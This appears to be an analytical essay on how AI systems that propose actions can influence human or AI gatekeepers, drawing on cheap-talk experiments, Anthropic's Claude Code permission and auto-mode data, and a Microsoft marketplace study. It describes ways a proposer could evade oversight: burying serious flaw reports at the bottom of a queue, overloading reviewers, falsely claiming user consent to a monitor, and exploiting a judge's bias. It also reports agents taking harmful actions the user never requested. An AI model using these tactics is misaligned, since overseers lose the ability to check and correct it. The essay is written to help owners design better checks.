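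These students therefore had less influence than the theory allows. A capable AI would probably do better, since finding the best rule takes one line of arithmetic, and the language models that He and colleagues tested could already announce such a rule and show the calculation. Experiments with human senders may therefore understate what an AI proposer could achieve. For the same reason, an owner shouldn't expect a ban on false reports to help as much as it did here. When rules were binding, the ban more than doubled the information senders conveyed. In theory it should have made no difference, and the advantage would disappear if the sender made no mistakes.

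The student receivers treated promises fairly sensibly, paying little attention to an announced rule that applied only 20% of the time and much more to one that was fully binding. By contrast, the language-model listeners studied by He and colleagues often accepted an announced rate of lying that nothing enforced. The students still made errors that lost some of the information in the messages. When the rules were binding and lying was allowed, the correlation between the ball and the students' guesses was 0.22, compared with 0.34 for a rational receiver given the same messages.

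Most receivers guessed red once the evidence passed some threshold, but the threshold differed from person to person. This variation can protect an owner. Suppose judges' thresholds for conviction are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, and the prosecutor doesn't know which judge will hear the case. The chance of conviction then equals the posterior probability of guilt. Since the posteriors must average to the prior of 30%, the prosecutor wins 30 cases in 100 with any investigation, whereas she would win 60 before a judge with a known threshold of 50%. Judges with badly chosen thresholds still make mistakes, and a prosecutor who learned each judge's threshold would regain her advantage.

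### Listeners who believe too much

Cai and Wang (2003), in *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, tested the theory of the biased adviser in three main sessions, each with 28 to 32 students, mostly undergraduates at the University of California, Los Angeles. A sender saw a secret number (1, 3, 5, 7 or 9) and sent a message about it to a receiver, who then chose a number from 1 to 9. The receiver earned most by matching the secret number, and the sender earned most if the choice exceeded it by a known amount, the bias. Each could earn up to 110 points a round, and earned less the further the choice was from their ideal.

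| Sender's bias | Receiver's points: theory | Receiver's points: observed | Sender's points: theory | Sender's points: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 110.0 | 101.8 | 106.2 | 99.1 |
| 1.2 | 95.4 | 93.5 | 89.5 | 88.8 |
| 2 | 87.4 | 83.7 | 72.4 | 75.0 |
| 4 | 71.6 | 65.8 | 29.5 | 36.9 |

With a bias of 4, theory predicts that messages convey nothing and that the receiver always chooses 5. The senders were more honest than predicted. Their messages had a correlation of 0.39 with the secret number, which averaged 3.25 when they sent "5". A receiver who knew this could have scored higher than the theory predicts. But receivers trusted the messages too much and averaged 65.8 points, when they could have averaged 71.6 by ignoring every message and choosing 5.

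A rational receiver never loses on average by listening, but these receivers did, and the senders gained. Misplaced trust therefore gave the senders influence that they would not have had over a rational receiver. Cai and Wang also found no clear sign of learning in a session of 31 rounds. They suggest that some senders always tell the truth and some receivers always believe what they hear, so those receivers can be misled by senders who exaggerate.

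Real proposers write sentences, so senders limited to five numbers might behave artificially. *Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games* tested this by letting senders write text, and found that they still conveyed more information than theory predicts. Text made the outcomes more efficient, but senders benefited more than receivers.

People are also too trusting when information is withheld. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports a laboratory game in which senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news. Under the theory of unravelling, receivers should then assume the worst about anyone who stays silent, but many were not sceptical enough unless they received repeated feedback. Senders predicted receivers' reactions accurately on average, and those who expected to get away with silence withheld more.

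In the earlier example of four maintenance plans, a gatekeeper that always treated a silent proposer's plan as average would grant it €33,000. The three plans whose proposers stayed silent would be worth €14,000 on average, so the owner would overpay by an average of €19,000 per plan. Feedback might correct this mistake, but a gatekeeper seldom learns what a silent proposer was hiding. An owner with full logs of an AI's tests could supply that feedback by opening some of them after each decision.

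### What an approval rate can show

Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, normally asked users for permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93% of these requests, and by August 2026 the company was reporting 97% in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company thinks many people were approving requests without reading them.

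The approval rate alone can't show that, because it leaves out which requests the reviewer rejected. Suppose 10 of every 10,000 requests are dangerous. A perfect reviewer would approve the other 9,990, or 99.9% of the total. A reviewer who never rejected a safe request but caught only one dangerous request in seven would approve about 9,999, and one who approved everything would approve all 10,000. The three rates are almost identical, and all are above 97%.

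A skilled proposer would also have a high approval rate. In Romer and Rosenthal's model, an official who knows exactly what the voters will accept never loses a vote, however strict the voters are. An approval rate that rises as AI improves could mean that reviewers have stopped paying attention, that the proposals have become better, or that the AI has learned what they will approve.

Testing reviewers with requests known to be dangerous gives a more direct answer. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the study replaced one ordinary permission request with a plainly dangerous command, though approving it had no real effect. Of the testers, 143, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. An automated check by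 an AI model blocked 89% of the same commands, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers rejected six that the automated check missed.

Anthropic was using the study to justify making the automated check the default, so it had an interest in the result. The testers were also working on an artificial project, and people might take more care with their own code. But the fall from 17% to 5% suggests that reviewers pay less attention the more they review, as one would expect from Aghion and Tirole's account of overloaded superiors.

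Users could still say no, and they rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval. Plans are rarer than permission requests and give people more to disagree with, so comparing the two rejection rates doesn't prove that people review plans well. It does suggest that an owner will get more from a person's judgement by asking for it on a few large decisions instead of many small ones.

Many users also chose to review less. In Anthropic's figures, 62% had at some point switched off permission requests or told the tool to stop asking about shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the requests switched off. In the models, the accepted set is either fixed or changed by the proposer through evidence and argument. Here the gatekeepers enlarged it because reviewing was tedious, and a proposer could benefit without persuading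 them of anything.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of the manually approved sessions, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the sessions under the automated check. This is weaker evidence than the test with planted commands, because people who chose the automated check may have been doing different work.

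### Who decides what gets looked at

When a careful reviewer runs out of time, whoever orders the proposals has a good deal of influence. Suppose a software maintainer receives 100 reports of flaws, ten of them serious, and has time to read ten. If an honest assistant puts the serious ones first, the maintainer deals with all ten. In a random order, the maintainer would reach one on average. An assistant working to keep the serious flaws open could put them last, and the maintainer would reach none. The maintainer would have acted on any serious report after reading it, so the assistant has changed the outcome without changing the accepted set or causing a wrong decision.

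A more capable proposer lengthens the queue, while the reviewer's time stays the same. The owner can have someone else rank the reports, or check the proposer's ranking by reading some reports at random. If the maintainer read the top five reports and then drew five more at random from the other 95, they would have about a 43% chance of finding at least one serious flaw that a dishonest ranking had hidden. Doing this over several batches would probably reveal the dishonesty. Limiting submissions would also help, because a proposer allowed only ten reports has to leave out its weaker ones.

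The default for unread proposals also matters. A flaw stays open if nobody reads about it, so nothing changes. But if an unread proposal took effect automatically after a week, a proposer could get it adopted by overloading the reviewer.

In Claude Code's automated check, the designers decide in advance which actions get checked. Anthropic lets the agent read files and edit those inside the project without a check. A fast filter examines most other actions, and a slower review rechecks whatever it flags. In a test on 10,000 ordinary actions from Anthropic employees, the filter alone would have blocked 8.5%, and the slower review cut that to 0.4%. But the review also raised the share of dangerous actions missed, from 6.6% to 17% in a set of 52 real cases where Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. The set is small, so these rates are rough.

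### AI models as gatekeepers

Anthropic's automated check can make mistakes because an AI model makes the decision. To protect it, the designers show the model the user's messages and the commands the agent wants to run, but not the agent's commentary or the results its tools return. Anthropic did this because an agent could otherwise persuade the model to make a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user had already agreed. When Anthropic put the commentary and tool results back, the check did worse on cases where Claude had overstepped.

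Removing information helped here, though it could never help a rational judge. The agent in those cases was trying to do what the user wanted, so an explanation can mislead a fallible judge even when the proposer isn't hostile. But with less information, the check can't always determine where a detail came from. If the agent proposes to cancel a specific job that the user never named, the check can't distinguish a job the agent looked up from one it invented.

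In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but too readily concluded that the user had consented. A user who asks the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Bhatia and Neuman's distinction between following the rules and doing what the user wanted applies here, because the model has to infer consent from what the user said.

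*Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a Microsoft study, tested AI models that choose among competing offers. In simulated markets, AI agents acting for customers searched for a restaurant or a building contractor, talked to agents acting for the businesses, and accepted an offer. A customer's score was the value of getting everything it had asked for, minus the price. An order missing any required item or feature was worth nothing to the customer.

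GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result when they were shown the three best-matching businesses. Longer lists led to worse choices. In a market with 100 customers and 300 restaurants, raising the number of search results from 3 to 100 lowered customers' total score by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. A rational customer could have ignored the extra results. Most of the models contacted only a few businesses no matter how many they were shown. Only Gemini contacted them all, and it gained nothing by doing so.

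*Magentic Marketplace* offers a tentative explanation. The agents tended to accept early offers, and when the list was longer, the first offers were more likely to come from unsuitable businesses. A gatekeeper with this habit gives influence to whoever submits first, and an AI can draft a proposal much faster than a human rival. The owner can remove this advantage by collecting every offer before the gatekeeper sees any, and can test for the habit by presenting the same offers in a different order. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently. But the good results with three well-chosen businesses also suggest that drawing up the shortlist can matter more than making the final choice.

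An AI judge might also favour work that resembles its own. This preference could make influence easier, though it wouldn't itself be influence in the sense used here, because it would help an AI's proposals whatever the AI's aims were. Suppose an AI gatekeeper scores plans out of 100 and adds ten points to any plan written in its own style, and a human has submitted a plan worth 80. An AI proposer with the same style can win with any plan worth more than 70. A proposer that shares the owner's aims will still submit the best plan it can find, but one with other aims can submit a plan worth 71, leaving the owner nine points worse off than with the human's plan. The risk would probably be greatest if the proposer and the gatekeeper were copies of the same model. A gatekeeper from another developer might have less of this preference, though models trained on similar text could share it.

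### Varying only the proposer's aims

None of these studies measured influence directly. Cai and Wang changed the sender's aims, but they told the receivers about each change, so the receivers could adjust. Miao and colleagues gave AI agents opposing beliefs and showed that reviewers passed most of the resulting reports, but the reviewers weren't deciding on proposals with measurable value. The battery experiments by Zhou and colleagues came closer, but they tested only a mechanical gate, and their attacker differed from the ordinary proposers in skill as well as aims.

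A trial could test whether an AI that only proposes can steer a particular gatekeeper. Researchers would randomly give some copies of one AI model the owner's aims and others a different aim, such as favouring one supplier. All the copies would have the same tasks, tools and number of attempts, and the gatekeeper wouldn't know which kind of copy it faced. The researchers would then score every outcome by the owner's standards, treating a rejected proposal as leaving the status quo in place. The difference between the two groups' average scores would measure the model's influence. Repeating the trial with weaker and stronger models and the same gatekeeper would show whether influence grows with capability.

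The researchers could also separate the forms of influence by running three versions. In the first, the proposer would submit only proposals. In the second, it would also choose the tests, and in the third, it would add explanations as well. If the gap widened only in the third version, the owner could keep the AI's proposals and tests but hide its explanations from the gatekeeper, as Anthropic does. Approval rates wouldn't be enough to measure the gap, because both groups might have 97% of their proposals approved while the owner got much less from one than from the other.

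With human gatekeepers, such a trial would have to be fairly large. Suppose people approve a harmful proposal 10% of the time when the AI shares the owner's aims and 15% of the time when it doesn't. Researchers would need about 680 independent decisions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. If each person made one decision, that would take about 1,360 people, somewhat more than Anthropic's 1,053 testers. AI gatekeepers would be much cheaper to test, although repeated decisions by one model are not fully independent.

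A large gap would be easier to interpret than a small one, because an AI told to favour a supplier may search less hard, or hide its preference less well, than one trained to do so. Researchers could partly allow for this by training some copies to pursue the aim, as Zhou and colleagues did with their attacker.
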